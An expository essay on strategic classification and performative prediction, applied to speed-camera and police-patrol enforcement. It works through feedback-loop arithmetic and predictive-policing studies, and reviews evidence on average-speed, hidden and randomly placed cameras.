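Recent theory has begun to allow for people who misunderstand the rule. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) models people who misjudge how much each feature matters, and so put too much effort into some and too little into others. These mistakes can help or hurt the designer. A driver who wrongly believes that cameras issue tickets at 1 km/h over the limit drives more slowly than the rule requires, while one who overestimates the police allowance may speed more and get an unexpected ticket. In the paper's experiment, volunteers misjudged the rule most when it had many features with very unequal weights.

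*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's question to people who only partly know the rule or don't know which actions affect which features. This is a realistic concern for speed cameras, since a driver who doesn't know how an average-speed camera works may brake at each end of the section and speed in between.

Designers can also choose how much of a rule to reveal. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that full secrecy, besides being vulnerable to leaks, favours insiders who know how the system works. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, note that full disclosure can even benefit the designer. They study designers who must reveal some of the rule but can choose which parts. Queensland does something like this when it publishes a list of possible mobile camera sites without saying which ones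 are in use.

But people can learn what a designer hides. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) models a decision-maker who publishes several possible fairness rules and conceals which one applies. People start with a guess and update it after each decision until they have identified the real rule. In this model the learning is beneficial, because hiding the rule completely makes people waste effort and leads to more rejections of qualified applicants. With a fixed but unannounced camera, the same learning would gradually bring back the kangaroo effect, at least among regular drivers. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people can't see the current rule and respond to what they observed in the past, as a commuter might brake where a mobile camera stood last week.

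The cost of gaming can also change. Most models treat it as fixed, but *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) lets the current rule affect the future cost of gaming, and cites evidence that lax oversight can lower that cost. Camera enforcement plausibly works this way. Cameras create demand for warning apps and ghost plates, and once sellers meet that demand, other drivers can evade the cameras much more easily. A threshold based on earlier costs may then be wrong.

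A rule can also change the data even when nobody is trying to game it. For example, if a navigation system sends everyone down the fastest road, that road fills up and stops being the fastest. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats strategic behaviour as one case of a wider problem, in which using a model changes the data it is meant to predict.

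## Performative prediction: when enforcement changes its own data

An agency's offence records are an imperfect guide to where it should enforce next, because its past enforcement helped to produce them. Drivers slow down where they expect police or cameras, so last month's figures partly reflect last month's patrols. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of such situations, with strategic classification as a special case. A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

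### The framework

Let $\theta$ stand for the settings of a model, which may be as simple as one forecast number. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from the same distribution whichever model the designer chooses. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on which model is used, and $D(\theta)$ is the distribution that results from using the model $\theta$. The function $D$ is called the distribution map.

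A loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an observation $z$. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

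When an agency retrains a stable model on new data, it gets the same model back. That model still may not be the best choice, because the agency evaluated every alternative on data produced under the current model.

### Forecasting violations from patrol hours

Suppose an agency forecasts the weekly violations on a road and assigns one patrol hour for each violation it expects. With $\theta$ hours of patrols, the actual number of violations is $40-0.5\theta$. (The figures are invented.)

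Before the patrols start, the agency counts 40 violations, so it forecasts 40 and sends 40 hours of patrols. Violations fall to 20. The agency then cuts patrols to 20 hours, and violations rise to 30. The next counts are 25 and 27.5, and they settle near 26.7, where the forecast matches the count.

Now suppose the agency assigns 2.4 hours for each forecast violation. The road and its drivers are the same, but each unit of $\theta$, which is now just the forecast, removes 1.2 violations, so the count is $40-1.2\theta$. A forecast of 18.2 would come true, but retraining moves the forecast away from that value. Starting from 20, retraining gives successive forecasts of 16, 20.8, 15.0, 22.0 and 13.7, and each miss is 20% larger than the last. The swings grow forever in the formula, but real violations can't fall below zero, so the agency would end up alternating between very heavy patrols and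 none.

Real enforcement may produce similar swings. *A game theoretic approach to lowering incentives to violate speed limits* (2024), a Finnish study, cites work by Elvik in which violations fell while police were controlling traffic and rose when they weren't. Rational drivers would have no reason to alternate like this in the study's simple game, so the study attributes the swings to drivers overcorrecting as they learn how much enforcement there is.

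### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model when

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the furthest the data can move for each unit of change in the model, measured by the earth mover's distance (the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into another). The convexity $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If $\gamma$ is high, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model, so the best model is easy to identify. The smoothness $\beta$ is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the model or an observation changes by one unit. If $\beta$ is high, a small change in the data can move the best model a long way.

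Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For the squared error $(y-\theta)^2$, both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are 2, so the condition for convergence is $\varepsilon<1$. With a response of 0.5, the distance halves each round, from 13.3 to 6.7 and then 3.3. With a response of 1.2, the condition fails and retraining does not converge.

Retraining may still settle when $\varepsilon$ is above the limit, as long as drivers respond weakly near the stable forecast. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ measures drivers' strongest response at any forecast, so it can exceed 1 on a road where the first few patrol hours have a large effect and later ones do little.

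An agency can also reduce the swings by changing its forecast more gradually. If it moves only halfway towards each new count, the unstable series becomes 20, 18, 18.2 and stays there. Perdomo and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for gradual updating, but it doesn't cover a response as strong as 1.2. Gradual updating works here because violations fall when the forecast rises. If they rose instead, and the response were still 1.2, smaller steps would slow the forecast's move away from a stable value but wouldn't stop it.

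Drivers who adapt slowly stabilize the series, as a cautious agency does. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe models in which only part of the population adapts in each round. If half the drivers adapt between one forecast and the next, the series is again 20, 18, 18.2.

### Stable models that aren't the best

In the patrol example, the stable forecast is also the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ, and Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, retell the example as lending. Applicants belong to one of two groups, $X=+1$ or $X=-1$, and repay with probability

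$$\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X.$$

Here $\mu$ is the difference that exists regardless of the bank's model, and $\varepsilon\theta$ is the difference the model adds. The bank predicts $\tfrac12+\theta X$. The stable model is $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the optimal one is $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

With $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the stable bank correctly predicts that 76.7% of the better group will repay. The optimal bank predicts 90%, but only 80% repay. The optimal bank still has a lower average squared error (0.170 instead of 0.179) because its exaggerated forecasts push the two groups' repayment rates further apart, which makes each applicant's outcome easier to predict.

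The school that admits families with many books can also get stuck at a stable rule. Suppose there are equal numbers of families at every number of books, and the school starts with a threshold of 100. Most of the families that then have exactly 100 books bought some of them to qualify, so the school raises the threshold to 101. It keeps adding one book a year until the threshold reaches 119. By then the school wants half of the families at the threshold, so another increase would turn away as many wanted families as unwanted ones. Retraining never reaches 139, the threshold that would sort every family correctly.

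Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for a suitably curved loss, the stable and optimal models are at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L_z$ is the most the loss can change when an observation changes by one unit. The gap is therefore small when people react weakly, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that it can otherwise be large. They develop methods that minimise the performative risk directly.

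The optimal model is harder to find than a stable one. An agency can check whether a forecast is stable by using it and seeing whether it comes true. But the designer can't know that a model is optimal without knowing how people would respond to all the others, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. The school would have to try 139, or work out what would happen if it did, although it has no reason in its own data to go above 119.

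### Accuracy is not safety

Accuracy may also be the wrong goal. In the first patrol example, the agency still has 26.7 violations a week with its most accurate forecast, but it could have far fewer.

| Forecast and patrol hours | Actual violations | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 too low |
| 26.7 | 26.7 | None |
| 40 | 20 | 20 too high |
| 60 | 10 | 50 too high |
| 80 | 0 | 80 too high |

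With 60 hours of patrols, violations fall to 10, so a forecast of 60 violations would be far too high. An agency that retrained its model on that result would cut patrols to 10 hours, and violations would rise to 35.

The agency has to choose between predicting behaviour and changing it. If it wants to change behaviour, its loss should count the harm from violations and the cost of patrols, not the forecast error. Suppose each violation causes $100 of harm on average and a patrol hour costs $40. An hour of patrols prevents half a violation, worth $50, so the agency should keep adding hours until it reaches 80. If an hour costs $60, it shouldn't patrol at all. The accurate forecast of 26.7 isn't the right number of hours in either case. (On a real road the benefit of each extra hour would probably shrink, so the best number would lie somewhere in between.)

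Social scientists worried about a different problem, whether forecasts that influence people could be accurate at all. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people could respond to them in ways that made them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts that come true on average do exist. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that a forecaster can also find them efficiently, however abruptly people respond. The proof allows forecasts to include some randomness and covers cases where the forecast changes the outcome but not the information it was based on.

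But Perdomo proved that a forecaster can match the true probabilities perfectly and still have the highest possible performative risk, which is the average error after people react to the forecast. For example, if an agency publishes the share of drivers it expects to speed, and drivers treat the figure as normal behaviour, exactly that share might speed. A forecast of 50% would then come true, but it wouldn't help predict whether any one driver will speed. Its squared error would be 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would both have no error, so an agency that judged forecasts only by accuracy would have no reason to prefer the one that leads to nobody speeding.

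Drivers don't follow forecasts that closely, but their idea of normal driving may affect how they drive. The Finnish study cites a finding that fast drivers gave higher estimates than slow drivers of how many others were speeding. This doesn't prove that such beliefs make people speed, because fast drivers may simply like to think that others speed too.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a mitigation view of performativity, in which designers model people's responses and adjust the system to counteract them. That makes sense for a bank that wants to know who will repay a loan. But traffic enforcement is meant to change how people drive, so an agency that made its forecasts unaffected by drivers' responses would have given up on deterrence.

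### Choosing camera sites from ticket data

The patrol example assumes that the agency can count every violation. But an agency that relies on tickets sees offences only where it has cameras, which creates a second feedback loop. Researchers have studied this loop mainly in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer who covers two areas. An urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each area. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

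If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer never finds that out. The share of patrols settles at a random level that depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the area with the 11% rate eventually gets all the patrols.

This can take a very long time. If the urn starts with many balls, split evenly, and never loses any, then by a rough calculation the number of balls for the second area would have to grow about 31-billion-fold before that area got 90% of the patrols. The loop works much faster when the difference between the areas is larger or the system discards old records. In a simulation based on Oakland, California, where 1% of the balls disappeared each day, patrols converged over 1,000 days on the busier of two neighbourhoods, even though it had only 56.7% of their combined crime.

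Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop because they also come from areas without patrols, but Ensign and colleagues found that the loop persists. Their remedy is to discard a share of the crimes officers discover in each area equal to that area's share of patrols. If one of two areas gets 90% of patrols, the system should discard 90% of the crimes officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. When the researchers applied this to PredPol, a commercial policing system, its predictions varied around the correct split between the areas, though with a lot of noise.

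Their work built on a 2016 simulation of drug policing by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. As *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) describes it, arrests drew more police to Black communities, and the extra police made more arrests, which seemed to confirm the original prediction. Discounting those arrests addresses this feedback loop but not bias in residents' crime reports.

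The loop isn't inevitable. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) tested three systems on crime data from Baltimore. Racial bias grew in most scenarios, but not when the pattern of crime changed enough to send police to different neighbourhoods.

The same thing could happen with a mobile speed camera. Suppose two roads have the same amount of speeding, but past records show 60 tickets on one and 40 on the other. An agency that divides the camera's days in proportion will send it to the first road 60% of the time and issue about 60% of its tickets there, which will seem to confirm the old records.

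This is easier to correct for cameras than for police patrols. The agency knows how long each camera operated and often how many vehicles passed, so it can compare tickets per hour or per vehicle, which gives both roads the same rate. But a road that never gets a camera has no rate, and on every road the ticket data omit speeding cars with unreadable plates.

Correcting for camera hours doesn't remove the effect of deterrence. Ensign and colleagues exclude this effect by assuming that patrols don't change the crime rate. Suppose a road has four speeding vehicles an hour without enforcement, and each weekly hour of camera time lowers that number by 0.05 as drivers learn to expect the camera.

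| Camera hours a week | Speeding vehicles an hour | Tickets a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 |
| 40 | 2 | 80 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 |

The road produces 60 tickets a week with either 20 or 60 camera hours, although speeding is three times as common with 20. An agency that wanted as many tickets as possible would choose 40 hours. An agency that removed cameras from sites with few tickets would remove a camera that had eliminated speeding.

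Ranking roads by tickets per hour stops cameras from attracting more cameras, but it makes a road that cameras have made safer look as if it never needed them. The agency moves the camera elsewhere, speeding returns, and the forecast swings as it did with the patrols. To avoid this, the agency has to estimate how much drivers would speed without a camera, which it can't do from its tickets.

Drivers can also switch to a parallel street without a camera. The first road then produces fewer tickets, and the extra speeding on the second goes unrecorded. The agency sees an improvement even if total speeding hasn't changed.

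Ticket data also cause problems for researchers. Gauriot and Wisniewska had records of every speeding offence detected in Queensland, but had to infer from the tickets when and where each mobile camera was operating. A camera that issued no fines did not appear in their data, and one that caught fewer drivers could look as if it had operated for less time. This is one reason they couldn't tell whether the fall in mobile-camera fines came from better driving or less enforcement.

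New York's method of ranking streets avoids the first loop because it uses police crash records and GPS speeds from city vehicles, which are collected whether or not a street has a camera. But enforcement still affects these figures, so a street where cameras have reduced crashes will fall in the ranking. The city would be wrong to conclude that the street no longer needs cameras.

### What recent theory adds

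The results of a pilot scheme may not apply to people outside it. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained on a sample of people when the sample, the wider population or both react to the predictions. In one example, a navigation company tests its route forecasts in San Francisco before releasing them across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the reactions of drivers in the test make the forecasts look right, while everyone else's reactions make them wrong.

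Rodemann and colleagues proved limits on how large the resulting errors can be. They illustrated the limits with German employment records, supposing that job centres send people to training when a model predicts they will be unemployed long-term. As the centres send more people, the guarantee on what the model can learn about job seekers in general gets weaker. A camera trial involves a similar trade-off, because the more it changes driving at the test sites, the less researchers can learn from the new data about how people drive without cameras.

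Feedback also increases the amount of data a forecaster needs. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, consider forecasts that give a set of likely outcomes, which should contain the true one in, say, 90% of cases. They want this to hold once retraining has settled. If $L$ is the strength of the feedback, the data needed grow roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(1-L)^2}.$$

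At $L=0.5$ the forecaster needs about four times as much data as without feedback, and at $L=0.9$ about 100 times as much. Once $L$ reaches 1, no method can guarantee useful forecasts of this kind in every situation. The theorem is about the worst case, so useful forecasts may still be possible in a particular situation. $L$ measures how much the probabilities of events can change, so it isn't the same quantity as the $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 in the patrol example.

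Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues drop the assumption that people respond to the model an institution actually uses. In their theory, a bank can publish one model for applicants to react to and make decisions with another. They proved that this can lower the institution's risk below what any single model could achieve.

In traffic enforcement, this would mean announcing more patrols than the agency intends to run. Suppose the agency announces 60 hours of patrols and drivers believe it. Violations fall to 10, so the agency can correctly forecast 10 and send only 10 hours of patrols. It gets the safety of heavy enforcement and an accurate forecast, and saves 50 hours of police time.

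The trick works only while drivers believe the announcement, and regular drivers would soon notice that they rarely saw a patrol. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also measure the harm to people who are misled. They find that users still aren't well protected when an institution considers this harm out of concern for its reputation, and they argue for regulation. Their main examples are companies misleading customers for profit. Exaggerating patrols to prevent crashes is easier to defend, but a public agency that did it could lose the trust it needs to keep its cameras.

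Several agencies may also affect the same drivers. Kehrenberg and colleagues review models in which each institution has its own population but people take all the institutions into account. Neighbouring towns with speed cameras would fit, since a commuter ticketed in one may slow down in both or start driving through the other. Retraining in every town can still converge under conditions like those for a single agency. But a town that looks only at its own figures may credit its cameras with a change that its neighbour caused.

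A more basic difficulty is that the standard theory assumes people have finished adapting before the institution retrains its model. Traffic may adjust to new route advice within hours, but borrowers can take years to learn how a lending rule works. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution when people adapt slowly and the institution can learn how they respond only by using the model on them. Drivers probably fall somewhere in between. They can learn where a fixed camera is in a few trips, but may take much longer to notice a new pattern of patrols.

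### The missing field test

Nobody seems to have published a field test of performative prediction in traffic enforcement, and real-world experiments are rare in performative prediction research generally. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected a real distribution map, which would require using many different models and recording how people responded to each. Most experiments take an existing dataset, such as credit records, and add an assumed reaction. The case for applying the theory to cameras therefore rests on models like the patrol example and on the analogy with predictive policing, where much of the evidence also comes from simulations.

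The closest work on real traffic uses security games, in which an enforcer plans patrols knowing that others will respond. Rosenfeld, Maksimov and Kraus (2020), in *When Security Games Hit Traffic*, describe a system that Israeli traffic police use to allocate their units. They report meaningful benefits over the usual methods, but they did not test whether repeated retraining stabilizes. *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games* (2024) uses parking data from Stanford University to compare its own enforcement plans with the university's and with random checks. That comparison is a simulation, so the drivers' responses come from the model.

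An agency could test drivers' response to enforcement directly by randomly assigning different amounts of it, including none, to similar roads and measuring speeds with sensors that run all the time. After giving drivers time to adapt, it could plot violations against enforcement hours. The slope would show how strongly the agency could react to each new count before its forecasts began to swing. It would also show how many violations each extra hour prevented, which matters more for safety than whether the forecast came true.

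## Average-speed, hidden and randomly placed cameras

Drivers can avoid a ticket from a visible fixed camera by slowing for a few hundred metres. An agency can make this tactic less effective by measuring speed over a longer stretch, hiding the camera, or moving it in ways drivers can't predict. The evidence on crashes is strongest for average-speed cameras. The case for hidden and random enforcement relies more on theory, a driving simulator and unusually detailed Belgian police records.

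### The arithmetic of average speed

On a 5 km average-speed section with a limit of 100 km/h, a driver who keeps to the limit takes 180 seconds. A driver who does the first half at 130 km/h uses only 69 seconds, so the second half has to take at least 111 seconds, which means driving it at about 81 km/h. With a limit of $L$ and a speed of $v_1$ in the first half, the highest speed in the second half that keeps the average legal is

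$$v_2=\frac{1}{\frac{2}{L}-\frac{1}{v_1}}.$$

Both drivers take 180 seconds. A driver who gains time by speeding has to lose it again before the second camera, so speeding doesn't help them arrive sooner.

Driving at 130 km/h and then 81 is still more dangerous than driving at a steady 100. If each extra km/h adds 3% to the risk of an injury crash, as the World Health Organization estimates, the risk is about 2.4 times as high in the first half and 0.6 times as high in the second, or 1.5 times as high overall. The cameras would record this driver as compliant. But this kind of driving is presumably rare except among people who enjoy going fast and people who notice the cameras only partway through.

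### Crashes on average-speed sections

*The Effectiveness of Average Speed Cameras in Great Britain* (Owen, Ursachi and Allsop, 2016) provides the main British evidence. It catalogued 51 permanent systems installed since 2000 and analysed 25 of them, covering 294 km of road. The excluded sites included the newest ones and those where the speed limit had changed or there had been earlier cameras, among others. The study compared monthly collisions at the 25 sites since 1990 with those on the same class of road in the same area. Fatal and serious collisions fell by 36.4% (95% confidence interval 25% to 46%), and all injury collisions by 16% (9% to 22%).

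Authorities tend to choose a site after a few bad years, so Owen and colleagues excluded those years from the "before" period when calculating these figures. Fatal and serious collisions in the excluded years were 24.9% above the sites' usual level. Measured from those years, the fall would have been about 49% instead of 36.4%. A simple count of the three years before and after installation showed a fall of 50%, from 146 collisions to 73, though it covered only 117 km of road.

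The adjustment isn't perfect, because the researchers had to estimate which years had led to the choice of site in 11 of the 25 cases. If they guessed wrong, the "before" figures still include some of the bad luck. But two small checks are reassuring. At a handful of places that authorities had shortlisted for cameras but couldn't afford to equip, collisions fell by only 3% compared with similar roads, which could easily be chance. At two sites where authorities installed cameras to protect structures such as bridges and tunnels, rather than because of a bad crash record, injury collisions fell by 24%.

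In Norway, the effect on the worst injuries looks even larger. *Evaluation of the crash effects of section control* (Høye, 2014) used the empirical Bayes method on 14 sites and estimated that the number of people killed or severely injured fell by 49% to 54%. Injury crashes fell by an estimated 12% to 22%, but the 12% estimate was not statistically significant.

Norway's sites are unusual. Medical Xpress' *Section speed control reduces the number of killed and severely injured* (2015), a release from the institute that did the study, reports that eight of the 14 are in tunnels, seven of them under the sea. Most of the tunnel sites monitor only one direction, usually a steep descent. Eight sites already had ordinary speed cameras, and the study adjusted for the assumed effect of those cameras, so part of the estimated benefit depends on that assumption. The "after" periods averaged only 1.8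 years.

Drivers could speed up after the last camera to make up time, but Høye found that injury crashes fell by 46% in the 3 km beyond the enforced sections. Cameras would be unlikely to have a larger effect there than where they measure speed, so the true reduction is probably smaller. Still, a large rebound in crashes beyond the cameras seems unlikely. The British study can't be used to check this, because it counted collisions only up to about 15 seconds' drive past the last camera.

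### Are they better than ordinary speed cameras?

The Dutch road safety institute SWOV's *How effective are speed cameras and average speed checks?* compares two meta-analyses. In one, camera enforcement reduced all crashes by 19% and serious and fatal crashes by 21%. In the other, average-speed checks reduced all crashes by 30% and serious and fatal crashes by 56%.

The gap for serious crashes may be much smaller than that. Høye's 2014 meta-analysis, *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps*, found a 51% fall in fatal crashes at ordinary cameras and a 56% fall in fatal and severe-injury crashes at average-speed ones. The 51% may include some regression to the mean. The average-speed results are also based on just five estimates from four studies, compared with 63 estimates from 15 studies for ordinary cameras.

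TØI's *Speed cameras reduce the number of severe accidents by half* suggests that Norway's newer fixed cameras did about as well as average-speed cameras close to the camera site. The main advantage of average-speed cameras may therefore be that they achieve this effect over the whole section, however long it is, while a fixed camera's benefit fades with distance.

The drop in speed is also large enough to explain much of the drop in crashes, unlike the small dips near fixed cameras. *Automatic section speed control*, by Norway's public roads administration (Statens vegvesen), reports that average speeds fell by up to 10%, from about 90 km/h to 80. If each 1 km/h reduction prevents 4% to 5% of fatal crashes, a drop of 10 km/h should prevent about a third of them or slightly more. The possible benefit was smaller at sites where drivers were already slower.

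Newer British figures are harder to interpret. *Written evidence submitted by Transport for the West Midlands* includes a May 2025 business case, which estimates that the region's average-speed cameras prevent 0.9 fatal, 13.1 serious and 76 slight collisions a year. But it also found almost no effect on average speeds and only a slight reduction in the fastest driving. Those findings are difficult to reconcile unless a few very fast drivers were causing a lot of the crashes. The business case also cites a 43% fall in fatal and serious collisions on the A9 in Scotland, but doesn't compare the A9 with similar roads.

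Cost used to be a strong argument against these systems. Owen and colleagues put it at up to £1.5 million a mile in 2000 and about £100,000 a mile by 2016.

### What drivers can still do

A driver can beat an average-speed system by stopping. The longest British section is 46 km, which takes 27.6 minutes at 100 km/h. A driver who took a five-minute break in a lay-by could drive it at 122 km/h and still have a legal average. The shortest section is only 390 metres, so a driver at 50 km/h passes through it in 28 seconds and can speed up again almost as soon as after a fixed camera.

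Drivers can also turn off before the second camera, since the system calculates a speed only for cars that pass both. Owen and colleagues therefore advise against using average-speed cameras on roads with many junctions. The cameras suit motorways, rural roads and tunnels better than street grids.

Ghost plates are a bigger problem for average-speed cameras than for ordinary ones. A radar camera can measure a car's speed without identifying it, but an average-speed system has to recognise the same plate twice. If the plate is unreadable, the system has no speed to record, so the agency can't even count the offence. The system also misses some cars with ordinary plates. If each camera read 97% of plates and their failures were independent, the pair would match about 94% of cars.

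Some drivers escape because nobody processes the offence. In 2023/24 the West Midlands cameras detected about 136,600 apparent offences, but the police could process only 35,000. About 8,000 drivers went on a speed awareness course, 4,600 received fixed penalties and 1,200 went to court. Some of the rest will have been emergency vehicles, but on these figures only about one detection in ten had any consequence for the driver.

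That might still be enough to deter drivers. The fast driver in the two-speed example saved 51 cents' worth of time by speeding along the whole road, while a one-in-ten chance of a $50 fine costs $5 on average. The bigger danger is that regular speeders notice that no letter arrives and conclude the cameras don't work.

### Hiding the camera

If drivers can't see a camera, they can't slow down just for it. Marciano, Setter and Norman tested this in a driving simulator at the University of Haifa in Israel (*Overt vs. covert speed cameras in combination with delayed vs. immediate feedback*, 2015). Fifty-eight students each drove the same 24 km road on three days. The limit was 50 km/h for the first and last 6 km and 90 km/h in between.

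Half the students drove past ten visible cameras. The other half saw signs at the start for a camera zone, then drove past invisible cameras in the same places. Speeding at a camera reduced a driver's payment, while speeding at ten other points increased it slightly, to represent the appeal of driving fast. Some drivers in each half heard a shutter click whenever a camera caught them. The rest got an email about two days later.

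| Median speed (km/h) | 50 km/h limit | 90 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cameras, whole stretch | 52.6 | 84.6 |
| Visible cameras, whole stretch | 82.8 | 101.3 |
| Visible cameras, within 150 m of one | 52.4 | 79.7 |
| Visible cameras, between them | 87.6 | 105.1 |

With visible cameras, drivers went slightly above the 50 km/h limit near each one and nearly 90 km/h between them. With practice, they drove more slowly near the cameras and faster between them by the third day.

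Immediate feedback also reduced speeds. Drivers who heard the click had a median speed of 64.2 km/h in the 50 km/h stretches, compared with 71.2 km/h for those who waited for an email. When the cameras were hidden, drivers who got immediate feedback roughly kept to the limits from the first day, while those who got emails sped at first and slowed down after the first email.

These differences are too large to expect on a real road. A crash couldn't hurt anyone, and the most a driver could lose was a bonus of 10 shekels (under $3) per session. Marciano and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers may have thought the limit was 90 when it was 50. However, the drivers with hidden cameras passed the same speed limit signs and mostly kept to 50. Perhaps they paid more attention to the signs because they had no visible cameras to watch for.

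The hidden cameras were also unusually dense, with one every 2.4 km on average, and the researchers had told the drivers about them. The experiment shows what happens when drivers are sure there are cameras nearby but don't know exactly where. A camera that nobody knows about would deter only the people it had already caught. Three drives are too few to show whether drivers would learn where the hidden cameras were, as regular commuters might.

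Real-world evidence on hidden enforcement is less direct. Marciano and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that it may reduce crashes and average speeds more than visible enforcement does. They also cite the opposing view that visible cameras are better for slowing drivers at a known dangerous spot, where what they do a kilometre later hardly matters.

There is a reasonable argument for using both visible and hidden checks. *A game theoretic approach to lowering incentives to violate speed limits* cites Finnish work in which visible checks influence the many drivers who see them, while hidden checks make drivers feel that they could be caught anywhere. It also cites a recommendation to mix marked and unmarked police cars and publicise this. The work it describes doesn't compare the combination with either method alone.

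The main objection to hidden cameras is that they look like a way to make money, since a government that wanted drivers to slow down at a dangerous bend would surely tell them about the camera there. The finances don't always support this suspicion. In the West Midlands, where fines go to the national Treasury, the local partners receive about £13 in course fees for each offence processed, and processing it costs about £50. But drivers don't see those accounts, and the suspicion is sometimes justified.

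### When secrecy fails

One such circumstance appears in a model by the economist Edward Lazear. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, asks whether police should tell drivers where they are. Suppose $G$ patrols cover $Z$ road segments, one segment each. A driver gains $V$ from speeding on a segment and pays a fine of $K$ if caught. If the patrols are spread at random and drivers know only how many there are, they speed when

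$$\frac{KG}{Z}<V.$$

Suppose the police have 10 patrols for 100 road segments, and drivers gain 20 from speeding on a segment but face a fine of 100 if caught. If the police spread the patrols over the whole network, each segment has a 10% chance of enforcement and an expected fine of 10, so everyone speeds everywhere. If they instead announce ten fixed segments, drivers obey the limit on those ten. The police can do much better by announcing a zone of 50 segments and moving the patrols around at random inside it. The chance of meeting a patrol on a segment is then 20% and the expected fine is 20, which is just enough to deter speeding if drivers comply when they are indifferent.

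| Where the 10 patrols go | Chance on a covered segment | Expected fine | Segments without speeding | Fines collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random over all 100 | 10% | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ten announced segments | 100% | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| At random within an announced 50 | 20% | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| At random within an announced 60 | 16.7% | 16.7 | 0 | 1,000 |

(The last column assumes one driver per segment.)

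The largest zone that works is $GK/V$ segments, or 50 in this case. If the police announce 51, the expected fine drops to 19.6 and they deter nobody. With 20 patrols, or a fine of 200, they could cover all 100 segments and would have no reason to announce a smaller zone. Secrecy over the whole network therefore deters drivers only when there are enough patrols or the fine is high enough.

The fines column partly supports the complaint about revenue. In the table, thin, secret enforcement prevents no speeding but is the only kind that brings in money. Lazear draws the same contrast for tax audits. When auditors are scarce, announcing which deductions they will check prevents more cheating, but keeping it secret collects more in penalties. An agency with very few hidden cameras and a lot of income from fines should therefore worry that it is collecting money without preventing speeding, as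 in the table's first row.

Lazear was mainly interested in whether schools should tell pupils what will be on the exam. The published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), concludes that incentives need to be concentrated on people who would give up a lot by doing what is wanted. On the roads, those are the drivers who gain most from speeding. California's highway patrol did something similar over the July 4 weekend in 2004, when it announced that it would look for drunk drivers on 250 miles of Interstate 80.

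### Drivers who don't all want the same thing

The sudden failure at 51 segments happens only because every driver in the example gains exactly 20. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, allow the gain to vary. If $F(x)$ is the share of drivers who gain no more than $x$ from speeding, then enforcement with probability $p$ and a fine of $T$ leaves a share

$$1-F(pT)$$

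still speeding. They proved that the police never need more than two levels of enforcement, a high one and a low one. Which drivers get the high level can be arbitrary, as long as they know about it in advance.

Suppose 70% of drivers gain 5 from speeding and 30% gain 20, with the same 10 patrols and fine of 100. Spreading the patrols evenly now deters the 70% on every segment, for a score of 70 out of 100. Concentrating them on 50 announced segments deters everyone there and nobody elsewhere, for a score of 50. The best plan is to patrol 33 announced segments with a probability of 20% each and the other 67 with a probability of 5% each, which takes slightly fewer than 10 patrols. This deters everyone on the 33 segments and the 70% on the rest, for a score of about 80.

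Eeckhout and colleagues use the same reasoning to criticise Lazear's scheme, which leaves everything outside the announced zone unpatrolled, even though a little enforcement there could deter cautious drivers. But if each increase in enforcement deters fewer extra drivers than the last, the police do best to treat every road alike instead of running crackdowns.

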